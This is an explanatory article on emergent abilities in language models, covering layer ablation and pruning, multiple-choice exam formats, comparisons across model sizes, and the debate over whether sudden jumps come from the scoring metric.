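# Emergent abilities and ablation: what removing parts of a neural network can show about where its abilities come from

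## Abilities, scale and the ways of removing parts

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Some abilities, such as answering multiple-choice exams, have seemed to be absent in smaller models and to appear rather suddenly in larger ones. Researchers call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They disagree about whether the jumps are real or come from the way they score the answers. One way to investigate is to remove layers, weights or single components from a trained model that has the ability and see what fails. Removing any of these parts is called ablation.

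### Prediction, training and loss

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it uses its parameters, or weights, to assign each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The weights are numbers that training adjusts, and large models have billions of them. Before training, the weights are random and the predictions are useless. Training runs the model over a large amount of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually came next, and shifts the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable.

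Loss measures how poorly a model predicts tokens. If the model gave the correct token a probability *p*, the penalty is −ln *p*, and the loss is the average penalty over many tokens. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred, and zero for certainty. A model that guessed blindly, spreading its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, would have a loss of about 10.4. Any small improvement in *p* lowers the loss a little, whereas an exam score changes only when the model's top choice changes. Much of the dispute over metrics is about this difference.

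Scale can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training text or the amount of computation used in training. The three often grow together, but a developer can train a small model on a large amount of text, so anyone making a claim about scale has to say which quantity they mean.

### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers (80 in Meta's Llama-2-70B). Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block, also called an MLP. The attention heads move information from some tokens to others, so that the list for "it" can include information about the noun "it" refers to. The feed-forward block then processes each token's list separately. It consists of many neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the list, applies a simple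 non-linear function and writes its output back to the list.

What holds the parts together is a running sum known as the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the step from one layer to the next in this way, leaving out a rescaling operation:

*h*(ℓ) = *h*(ℓ−1) + attention output of layer ℓ + feed-forward output of layer ℓ

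Here *h*(ℓ) is the state of the stream after layer ℓ. Applying the equation at every layer shows that the final state is the original token list plus everything that every head and feed-forward block has added. The model computes its scores for the next token from this final state. Because layers do not overwrite the stream, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares it to a shared memory.

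A transformer still runs after a layer is removed because the sum loses only one term. The later terms change, however, because each layer computes its contribution from the stream that the earlier layers have built up, as Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*. Deleting layer 10 gives layer 11 an input unlike those it received in training, which changes its output and therefore the input to layer 12. Gromov and colleagues expected early layers to be harder to remove than late ones, because the disturbance from an early deletion passes through more layers.

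### Exams, chance level and two ways of asking

The most common test in this research is MMLU. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so the chance level is 25%. Untrained crowd workers scored 34.5%, and the team estimated that experts would score about 90%. To test GPT-3, OpenAI's large model at the time, they gave it each question with its lettered options, often after up to five solved examples, and ended the prompt with "Answer:". They counted the most probable of the tokens A, B, C and D as the model's answer.

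A model that scores 25% on such a test may lack the information. It may also have the information but lack the separate skill of answering in a set format. Very little ordinary text consists of a list of options followed by a single capital letter, so the model may be unable to connect the information to a letter.

Testers can partly separate the two by changing the question format. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for running these exams, gives the example of a grade-school question about whether Earth's core is mostly basalt, iron, magma or quartz. In the letter format, the model receives all four options with their labels and has to predict "B". In the cloze format, it receives only the question, and the tester appends each answer in turn and records how probable the model makes it. Longer answers tend to get lower probabilities because each additional token multiplies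 the probability by a number below one. Testers usually correct for this by dividing the logarithm of the probability by the answer's length, or by comparing the probability with that of the same words without the question.

The choice of format can create or remove a sudden rise. Gu and colleagues tested one open model, OLMo-7B-0424, on MMLU in both formats throughout its training. The cloze scores were informative early on, while the letter scores stayed at chance until about 400 billion training tokens. After that, the letter scores climbed past the cloze scores, which levelled off. The pattern was similar among 15 finished models on ARC-Challenge, a science exam, where the eight weakest scored close to chance with letters but above it with cloze.

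Cloze can underestimate strong models, and it has no sensible way to handle an option such as "none of the above". Llama3-70B, the strongest of the 15, scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with letters and 69.0% with cloze. The OLMES standard therefore runs both formats and keeps the better score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on a later generation of OLMo models, uses letters alone for MMLU because all the relevant models do much better that way. This is reasonable for ranking strong models, but it leaves out the early part of the curve, which matters most for finding out when an ability first appears.

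### Four operations that are easy to confuse

Researchers have several ways to get a lesser version of a model for comparison, and the results mean different things depending on the method.

Training a smaller model means starting from scratch with fewer random weights. These weights all develop together, and the result is a complete network. The four sizes of GPT-3 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested are separate models trained in this way.

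Pruning permanently deletes weights, heads or layers from a trained large model. The remaining weights were learned while the deleted ones were still in place. Gromov and colleagues removed blocks of neighbouring layers from Llama-2-70B and other models, then often repaired the mismatch by briefly training the remaining layers on another 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, a step called healing. A 70-billion-parameter model that has lost half its layers has about as many weights as a 35-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, but there is no reason to expect the two to behave alike.

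It is also possible to disable a part only while the model runs. The stored weights stay as they are. The researcher intercepts the output of, say, one attention head and puts something else in its place: zeros, the head's average output, or its output on a different text. The effect of the part is then a subtraction, which Barez and colleagues write in essence as

effect = *M*(normal run) − *M*(run with the substitute)

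where *M* is a chosen measure of performance, such as the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. Once the run is over the model is whole again, so a researcher can try a great many heads and neurons one after another.

To retrain a model without some part or some data, researchers start again from the beginning, or from an earlier checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training), and leave that part or data out. Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a team led by O'Brien trained three models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with different filters on the training text. Filtering could keep the models from learning knowledge that served as a stand-in for dangerous biological expertise.

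These procedures differ mainly in how much the rest of the network can adjust. A small model, or one retrained without a part, can learn another solution over the whole of training. A pruned model can adjust only during healing, the short period of further training after pruning, if there is one. A model with one head switched off for a single run cannot change its weights at all. Removing the same layer may therefore ruin performance under one procedure and do no harm under another, and both results can be correct.

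### Three questions

Researchers test whether an ability appears abruptly with scale by comparing models trained at different sizes. On MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 models with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, while the model with 175 billion scored 43.9%. The comparison includes no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so it is impossible to tell from these scores where the apparent jump began or how steep it was. Scoring the same answers with a different metric might also show a more gradual improvement.

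To find out which parts a trained model needs for an ability, researchers can prune or disable parts of it. When Gromov and colleagues removed layers from the Llama-2 models, MMLU accuracy held up well until 45% to 55% of the layers were gone, then fell sharply to chance. An ability may not disappear the same way it appeared, so this fall is not necessarily the GPT-3 jump in reverse, though the two look alike on a graph. The fall comes from removing layers from one finished network, while the GPT-3 jump comes from comparing networks that were trained separately.

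To find out how training produced an ability, researchers have to watch training or interfere with it. The survey by Barez and colleagues gives the example of a 2022 experiment by Chan and others, who trained transformers on artificial sequences to study in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. The ability arose only when items in the data recurred in bursts and there was a long tail of rare classes. With uniform data, the networks stored the answers in their weights instead.

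An answer to the second question can easily be mistaken for an answer to the third. Removing the fuse from an old radio silences it, which shows that the radio needs its fuse. But the fuse only lets current through, while the tuner, amplifier and loudspeaker turn a broadcast signal into sound. The experiment also doesn't show how the radio was designed and built, or even whether the fuse was added before or after the other parts.

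Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, removed transistors one at a time from a simulation of the chip in an early Atari games console and checked whether it could still start each of three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing some of the others stopped exactly one game. Engineers understand this chip completely and know that it has no transistor dedicated to Donkey Kong, for example, although the removal results alone could suggest one. The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, which one game happened to depend on in a way the others did not.

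Unlike the parts of a radio or a chip, the parts of a neural network can change function during training. The survey by Barez and colleagues cites work in which the components that carried out an algorithm changed while the algorithm persisted, and work in which heads that had continued repeated sequences later took on a different role in learning from examples. A head that the finished model needs for an ability may therefore have had no part in it when the ability first appeared. The survey also cites Naomi Saphra's 2023 argument that studying only the final checkpoint risks getting the origin of a structure wrong.

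### Necessary and sufficient parts

A part is necessary for an ability if the ability fails without it, and sufficient if it can produce the ability with everything else neutralised. A fuse is necessary for a radio to play music, for example, but not sufficient. To test sufficiency, researchers let the chosen parts work normally and feed the connections outside them with activity from a run on an altered text that lacks the relevant information. If the network still gives the right answer, the chosen parts are sufficient.

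Barez and colleagues define a necessary part in one place as one whose removal degrades the behaviour, and in another as one whose removal makes the behaviour disappear. A head whose removal lowered an exam score from 70% to 60% would meet the weaker definition but not the stronger one, so a claim of necessity is of little use unless it includes the size of the drop.

A part can fail the test of necessity and still be important. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, a review of memory research, gives the example of the dentate gyrus, a region of the hippocampus. Several studies had argued that animals can retrieve memories without it, and on that evidence alone researchers might have missed that activating it can be enough to bring a memory back. Important parts usually fail the test because of redundancy, which *Advancements in the Quest to Map, Monitor, and Manipulate Neural Circuitry*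 also describes as a complication for such experiments on brains. If two attention heads do the same work, the ability survives the removal of either one but not of both. Later parts of a network may also change their output in a way that offsets the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Barez and colleagues report that a set of parts is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that the sets researchers find typically account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the behaviour.

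The result of an ablation depends on the test conditions as well as the part removed. Gromov and colleagues reason that if removing a layer leaves exam scores intact, the weights in that layer are not necessary for storing the knowledge those exams require. That is a fair inference for the exams they ran, but the same removals steadily raised the loss on ordinary text, and any amount of pruning hurt performance on a set of school mathematics problems. When the model was trained a little more between the removal and the exam, a step called healing, the result shows only that it could do without those layers after the extra training.

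## Comparing models of different sizes

The debate over emergence began with graphs that plotted test scores against size for separately trained models. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out that loss on ordinary text fell smoothly enough to forecast as developers increased parameters, data and computation together, but scores on particular tasks did not always improve as smoothly. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters solved under 1% of three-digit additions, the 13-billion-parameter model solved 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model solved 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models scored below 30% on MMLU at every size under 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion.

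Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a model's performance on one task to predicting the weather on one day, which is harder than predicting a seasonal average. Any one task is a tiny part of the text that a model learns to predict. Suppose the answers to addition problems make up one token in 100,000. If the probability of the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.8, the loss on those tokens drops from 4.6 to 0.2, but the average loss falls by only about 0.00004. The loss curve can therefore be smooth even if the model's arithmetic changes abruptly, though a smooth curve is not evidence of an abrupt change.

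### A definition in two parts

The usual definition of an emergent ability comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and extrapolating from those models does not predict that larger ones will have it. Wei and colleagues treat the second condition as a consequence of the first. If every small model scores at chance, a trend line through their scores is flat and predicts chance for the large models too. This applies only to forecasts based on those scores, since another measurement of the same small models, such as the probability they give to the correct answers, might already be improving.

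Their paper surveys results that others had published for several families of models, mainly GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla, LaMDA and PaLM. A family is a set of models that one developer trained at different sizes by much the same recipe. Their main examples use few-shot tests, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples before the question. They plotted each model's score, usually accuracy, against the computation used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). They listed an ability as emergent at a given amount of computation if the models in a family scored near chance up to that amount and well above chance beyond it.

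| Test | Family | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, all 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 26 subjects | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 30 subjects | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
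| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while those with 70 to 280 billion did far better. Wei and colleagues found this striking because it could mean that a model must exceed a certain size before it can answer knowledge questions across many subjects.

Deciding whether a model does no better than guessing takes some judgement. Ganguli and colleagues describe the small Gopher models as a little better than chance. On an exam with nearly 16,000 questions, pure guessing would almost always score within about one percentage point of 25%, so even a score of 28% would be a sign of some ability.

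One forecast that failed concerned the Word in Context test, in which a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored at chance even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM kept the ordinary one-directional design, but its score still rose well above chance between 62 and 540 billion parameters.

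### Measuring a jump

BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tasks released in 2022, came with two measures of the shape of a curve, so that researchers need not judge it by eye. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, use the same measures and give the formulas. Line up the scores from the smallest model to the largest and take the step from each score to the next. Then

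linearity = *I* / √(mean of the squared steps)

breakthroughness = *I* / √(median of the squared steps)

where *I* is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest score belongs to a smaller model than the lowest does.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives an example with four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The scores rise in steps of 5, 10 and 70 points, for a total gain of 85. The median step is 10, so breakthroughness is 85/10, or 8.5. The large step dominates the mean of the squared steps, so linearity is only about 2.1. If the three steps had been equal, both measures would be 3. Breakthroughness is high when most steps are small compared with the total gain.

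BIG-bench tasks with high breakthroughness included detecting figures of speech and identifying chemical elements, though the jumps disappeared under metrics that gave partial credit. The measure also depends on which models happen to exist, even when the ability is the same. In the example, adding two more small models that score 5% would double breakthroughness to 17. Adding instead one model between the two largest, with a score of 55%, would lower it to 3.3.

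### What the comparison cannot separate

Most model families had only a few sizes, with wide gaps between them. For example, GPT-3's largest model used about 13 times as much computation as the next largest. The 175 billion parameters that Wei and colleagues list for MMLU are therefore only the first size tested above the threshold, if one exists.

Each point also usually comes from a single training run. Zhao and colleagues note that researchers rarely repeat a run with another seed, so a lucky or unlucky run can look like an effect of size.

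Even a perfect curve for one model family would leave the cause unclear, because many developers trained all the sizes in a family on the same amount of text, so parameters and computation rose together. Comparing families can separate the two, but other things also differ between families. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and used similar computation. PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion stayed near chance, although PaLM used less computation. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM benefited from better training data, with more code and more languages, and from a different way of splitting numbers into digits. Nobody had tested these explanations separately, because training the necessary models would have cost too much. Families also differ in how much they are trained on exam-style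 tasks, and *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) identifies this difference as a confounder.

An average score can also stay flat while the answers behind it change. Wu and Lo (2025) sorted questions by difficulty in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. As models grew, scores on the hard questions fell and later rose, while scores on the easy ones rose, dipped and then improved steadily. Among the smaller models the two patterns cancelled out, so the overall score barely moved. Sorting the questions on such a task may reveal changes among small models that the average hides.

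### Pooling thousands of models

Sun, Wang and Søgaard (2024) addressed this shortage of points in *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs* by using 1,186 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that ran the same tests on every model. For each test, they fitted a flexible smooth curve relating the logarithm of the score to the logarithm of the parameter count, and let each architecture have its own average level. A 2025 article by Sun and Wang added 4,569 models on six harder tests. Berti and colleagues report that none of the twelve curves had the sharp transition described in the 2022 definition. The curves were continuous and sometimes wavy or U-shaped. Gains became unpredictable beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier tests and about 84 billion on the harder ones, and some scores declined.

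This is good evidence that size alone doesn't reliably predict any given model's score, but much weaker evidence against jumps within a family. If ten families' scores each jumped from 25% to 60%, all at different sizes between 1 and 100 billion parameters, the average across families would rise gradually. Fitting a smooth curve also smooths out any jump in the data.

The make-up of the first sample adds to this difficulty. Some 54% of the models had the Llama architecture, and 63% were fine-tuned, meaning they were existing models that had been trained further. Many were therefore closely related, so counting them separately overstates the amount of independent evidence. A fifth of the sample had between 6.53 and 6.65 billion parameters, while only 2% had between 35 and 80 billion, so the fluctuations at the large end are based on few models. Allowing each architecture its own level does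 not correct for differences in training data among models with the same architecture. Sun and colleagues say that their curves have no flat initial stage, yet they report that MMLU scores did not rise until about 1.3 billion parameters.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, pooled about 7,000 models but looked at the upper edge of the scores and left the average aside. For each amount of computation, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. An S-shaped curve described this edge well:

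*q*(*z*) = *y*₀ + *L* / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bz*))

Here *z* is the base-10 logarithm of the number of training operations, *y*₀ is the floor, *L* is the height of the rise, and *a* and *b* set its position and steepness. Zhang and colleagues required *b* to be zero or more, so the fitted curve could not fall. The data gave some independent support for a steady rise, since the best scores after fine-tuning and similar steps increased with computation much more consistently than the scores of the base models. A base model trained with more computation often scored lower than one trained with less. The edge can therefore be smooth even when results for individual models are irregular. A smooth edge can also rise rapidly, because an S-curve with a large *b* looks much like a jump.

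### The threshold moves

Wei and colleagues warned that the scale at which an ability first appears can vary. They gave the example of instruction tuning, or training a model on tasks phrased as instructions. In one set of experiments, it hurt models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 68 billion. Soon afterwards, another team got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. A third team used human feedback to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model that people rated above much larger ones on a broad range of uses.

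The point at which MMLU scores rise above chance has moved in the same way. The 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model scored at chance in 2020, while OLMo-7B-0424, a 2024 model of nearly the same size, rose above chance partway through its training. In the leaderboard sample of January 2024, the flat part of the MMLU curve ended at about 1.3 billion parameters. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues got some models with half a billion parameters above 25% after further training on a mixture that included MMLU-style questions. Practice with the format accounts for a good deal of that result, but it still rules out 10 billion parameters as a minimum for scoring above chance.

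Part of the change probably comes from training small models for longer. The computation for a training run is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, a rule that Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) use in *Small-Scale Experiments*. By this rule, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 7.4 trillion tokens uses as much computation as the largest GPT-3. The threshold in parameters could therefore fall 25-fold while the threshold in computation stayed the same.

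Zhang and colleagues found similar stability on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam. From mid-2024 to March 2025, curves they fitted to one period's models still described the next period's models well. They estimated the best attainable score with 10²⁴ operations to be about 56%. On difficult mathematics problems, however, better methods kept raising the best score for a given amount of computation.

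### Extrapolating from small experiments

Whether anyone can predict an ability from small models depends partly on how well they train the small models. Lourie and colleagues studied the standard formula for loss,

loss = *E* + *A*/*p*^α + *B*/*d*^β

where *p* is the number of parameters, *d* is the number of training tokens, and researchers estimate the other quantities from experiments. *E* is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. Earlier work had found such formulas unreliable for models below about 100 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues fitted theirs to models with 4 to 34 million and tested it at 268 million.

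The formula worked, but only after a long search for good hyperparameters, the settings of a training run such as the size of each weight adjustment. With 4 combinations of settings per size, no pattern was visible. With 64 the pattern was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Good settings were much rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If researchers give every size the same light tuning, the small models will tend to look worse than they could, which exaggerates the benefit of size.

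The forecasts held across roughly a tenfold increase in parameters. Beyond that, they depended mostly on *E*, and estimates of *E* varied widely between repeated samples of 128 runs per size. Lourie and colleagues ran into this problem when comparing two places to put the normalisation step, which rescales the numbers inside a transformer. The design that started ahead stayed ahead when both designs shared one *E*, but the other eventually overtook it when each had its own.

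To predict an exam score, a developer must also predict ability from loss. Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that models with equal loss have similar abilities if they were trained on the same data. Comparisons between model families do not meet that condition. Even when the data is the same, the developer has to know what score corresponds to a loss that no model has yet reached. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale. A developer with well-tuned small models can therefore forecast the loss of a model ten times larger and still not know whether it will pass an exam that all the small ones fail.

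## Scoring the same answers with a different metric

Loss and exam scores are both calculated from a model's outputs, but in different ways, and the calculation alone can make a gradual improvement look sudden. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) questioned claims that a model family's outputs on a particular task change sharply and unpredictably as the models grow. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, they argued that many reported jumps came from the metric, the rule that turns outputs into a score. They suspected that the outputs themselves had changed smoothly. The paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, according to an AIhub interview with Miranda, *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024).

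### From loss to score

Suppose that the loss per token on some task falls smoothly as the number of parameters *N* grows, for instance as a power law:

loss = (*N*/*c*)^α

Here *c* is a positive constant and α is negative. The exact form is only an illustration, and any smooth decline would do. Because the loss on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct token,

*p* = e^(−loss)

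and *p* rises smoothly too. Now suppose that the correct answer is *L* tokens long, and that the tester gives one point if every token is right and nothing otherwise. Then

accuracy ≈ *p*^*L*

A tester could instead use token edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn the model's answer into the correct one. If the answer has the right length, this is roughly the number of wrong tokens:

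expected errors ≈ *L*(1 − *p*)

For a five-token answer, the two metrics give very different pictures of the same four models:

| Chance *p* of each token being right | Loss per token | Fully correct answers | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 86% | 0.15 |

Raising the probability that each token is correct from 0.5 to 0.7 removes one expected error from a five-token answer, and so does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9. But if token errors are independent, the first increase adds about 14 percentage points to exact-match accuracy and the second adds about 42.

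Raising *p* to the power *L* multiplies the loss by *L*. Under the power law, this has the same effect as dividing the number of parameters by a constant. If α is −0.5, a model needs 25 times as many parameters to get five tokens right as often as a smaller model gets one right. On a logarithmic axis of model size, the two curves have the same shape, but the five-token curve is further to the right. The curve for a long answer therefore looks more abrupt mainly because its flat beginning falls among the models that researchers test. The flat beginning of the single-token curve falls among models too small to appear on the graph.

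The formula *p*^*L* assumes that each token is right or wrong independently of the others and that every token is equally hard. Schaeffer and colleagues say both assumptions are false, but they found the approximation close enough to reproduce the general shape of the published curves. The independence assumption matters most when errors cluster. If a model got 70% of sums entirely right and every digit of the rest wrong, *p* would be 0.7 and accuracy would be 70%, but the formula with *L* = 5 would give 17%.

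All-or-nothing scoring can explain why the smaller models seemed unable to add at all, but it doesn't explain why the loss on addition fell so fast. On three-digit addition, GPT-3's score rose from 8% to 80% between its two largest models. If all the problems were equally hard, the total loss on an answer would be −ln 0.08, or 2.5, for the smaller model and −ln 0.8, or 0.22, for the larger. That would be about an 11-fold drop for a model about 13 times larger, which is far faster than loss on ordinary text falls.

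### Re-scoring GPT-3's arithmetic

To test the argument, Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from four models in the GPT-3 family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. When the correct answer was four or five digits long, accuracy showed the familiar jump as model size increased. The researchers then scored the same answers by token edit distance, and the improvement looked gradual. Because the answers were identical, the difference between the curves must have come from the metric.

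They also expected that the small models' scores of zero came partly from having too few test problems. A model with *p* = 0.3 gets a five-token answer right 0.24% of the time. It would have a 78% chance of getting none right on 100 problems, but on 10,000 problems it would get about 24 right. When the researchers generated more problems, every model scored above chance, even when scored by accuracy. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

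The second result is more informative because it concerns the metric that produced the jump. It shows that the small models had some of the ability, but Berti and colleagues point out that it doesn't show a gentle rise. The graph of the larger test has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10% to 100% takes up the same space as a rise from 0.01% to 0.1%. On several of the longer answers, accuracy was under 10% for models with 1 to 10 billion parameters and close to 100% for the largest. Berti and colleagues also object that the edit-distance curves are irregular at some answer lengths, and that the comparison with the formula is by eye, without error bounds or a statistical test. With four models and a 26-fold gap in size between the largest two, there is little basis for calling the curve between them smooth or abrupt.

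### Jumps across BIG-bench, and jumps made to order

Other developers had not opened their models to outside testing, so for the second test Schaeffer and colleagues used published results on BIG-bench. They reasoned that if a jump reflects a change in a model's ability at a task, it should appear under any reasonable metric. They calculated an "emergence score", which is the same measure that BIG-bench calls breakthroughness. Of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed any possible emergence. They also used a list of abilities that Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, had compiled by hand. More than 92% of those abilities appeared under just two metrics: exact string match, which requires the whole answer to be right, and multiple-choice grade, which gives a point when the correct option has the highest probability.

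The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used those two metrics. If nearly all tasks did, nearly all jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. But BIG-bench often scored one task in several ways, which makes the lack of jumps under the other metrics more informative. The researchers also warn that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, some combinations would probably look emergent by chance. They put the number of combinations at about a million, though their own figures multiply to roughly 90,000.

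According to Berti and colleagues, the analysis counted a combination as emergent only if its emergence score exceeded 100, and they suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might also qualify. The original paper's account of the analysis gives the formula but no cutoff. A cutoff of 100 would be very strict. If five models scored 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 95%, the total gain would be 93 points and the median step 2, for a score of 46.5. That is below the cutoff, though few people would call the graph smooth. The choice of cutoff therefore heavily affects the count of five metrics out of 39, but not the hand-compiled list.

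As a more direct check, the team took tasks on which the scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped under multiple-choice grade and re-scored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities the model gave to the options and the ideal probabilities, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest.

In the third test, the researchers tried to produce jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then measured the share of images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, and for some cutoffs that share jumped as the networks grew. They got similar results from transformers that had to classify several handwritten characters in a row without a mistake, and from networks that had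 to recognise a whole set of digits correctly. These experiments show that a metric can be enough to produce a jump, but not that it caused the jumps in GPT-3 or LaMDA.

### What the paper did not claim

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that some of the emergent abilities reported earlier appear to be mirages. They state that they are not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities, and they allow that other abilities may appear abruptly for reasons unrelated to scoring. They also note that several of the models were private, so outsiders could not re-score them.

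The paper's wording became more cautious. The preprint of May 2023 called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, while the final version says it may be responsible for some of them. Schaeffer made bolder statements in public. In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, he said that the mirage existed only because of the choice of metric, and that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". The experiments don't support claims this strong, because none of them forecast a larger model's score from the scores of smaller ones.

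### Multiple choice

The power argument does not apply to an exam such as MMLU when the model answers with a letter, because the answer is a single token, so *L* is 1 and *p*^*L* is *p*. Any distortion has to come from the rule that takes the most probable option as the model's answer. With two options, the score on a question jumps from zero to one when the probability of the right option rises from 0.49 to 0.51, then stays at one as the probability rises to 0.99.

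A jump on each question doesn't necessarily produce a jump in the exam score, though. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the general form:

*A* = P(*Z* > τ)

where *Z* is an underlying score that varies smoothly with scale, τ is the pass mark and *A* is the share of passes. If *Z* varies from question to question in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the share of passes goes from 16% to 84% while the average of *Z* rises by 2σ. When the questions differ widely in difficulty, that takes a long time and the exam score climbs gradually. It climbs steeply only if many questions cross the mark at about the same size. This could happen if they all depended on one shared skill, such as connecting an answer to its letter.

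Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation from loss to accuracy one step at a time:

1. Take the log-probability of the correct option, measured against every token in the vocabulary.
2. Convert it to an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of the options on offer, so that the options' shares add up to 1.
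4. Give one point if the correct option has the largest share.

The third step also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and the three wrong ones 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005. The correct option has 50% of the total, and the model gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct option 0.06, three times as much, but gives one wrong option 0.09 and the other two 0.005 each. The correct option's share falls to 37.5% and the model gets the question wrong, although its loss on the correct answer is lower.

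Even the correct option's share doesn't always determine the score. If that share is 40%, the model is right when the other three options have 20% each, but wrong when one of them has the remaining 60%. A share above 50% guarantees a right answer.

To measure how much each step weakens the relationship between score and training computation, the team tested five model families, some with several sizes and most with checkpoints from different points in training, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the score followed the amount of training computation. On ARC-Challenge, the science exam, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct option. After the third step, only about 40% did. Picking the top option lowered the correlations further. The metrics ranked in the same order in at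 least 82% of the comparisons across benchmarks, families and ways of summarising the correlations.

Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem. Moving probability from one wrong option to another may change the model's answer or have no effect, depending on how close each option's probability was to that of the correct one, so the effects don't cancel. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tended to rise together as computation increased, but for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. To forecast accuracy, a developer would also have to forecast the probability of each wrong option on each question, and it is unclear whether anyone can.

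This result limits the 2023 argument. The earlier paper described performance under continuous metrics as smooth and predictable, as if the two went together. The Brier score is continuous, but switching to it from accuracy did not restore the close relationship with computation. It uses the probabilities from the third step, which already take the competing answers into account.

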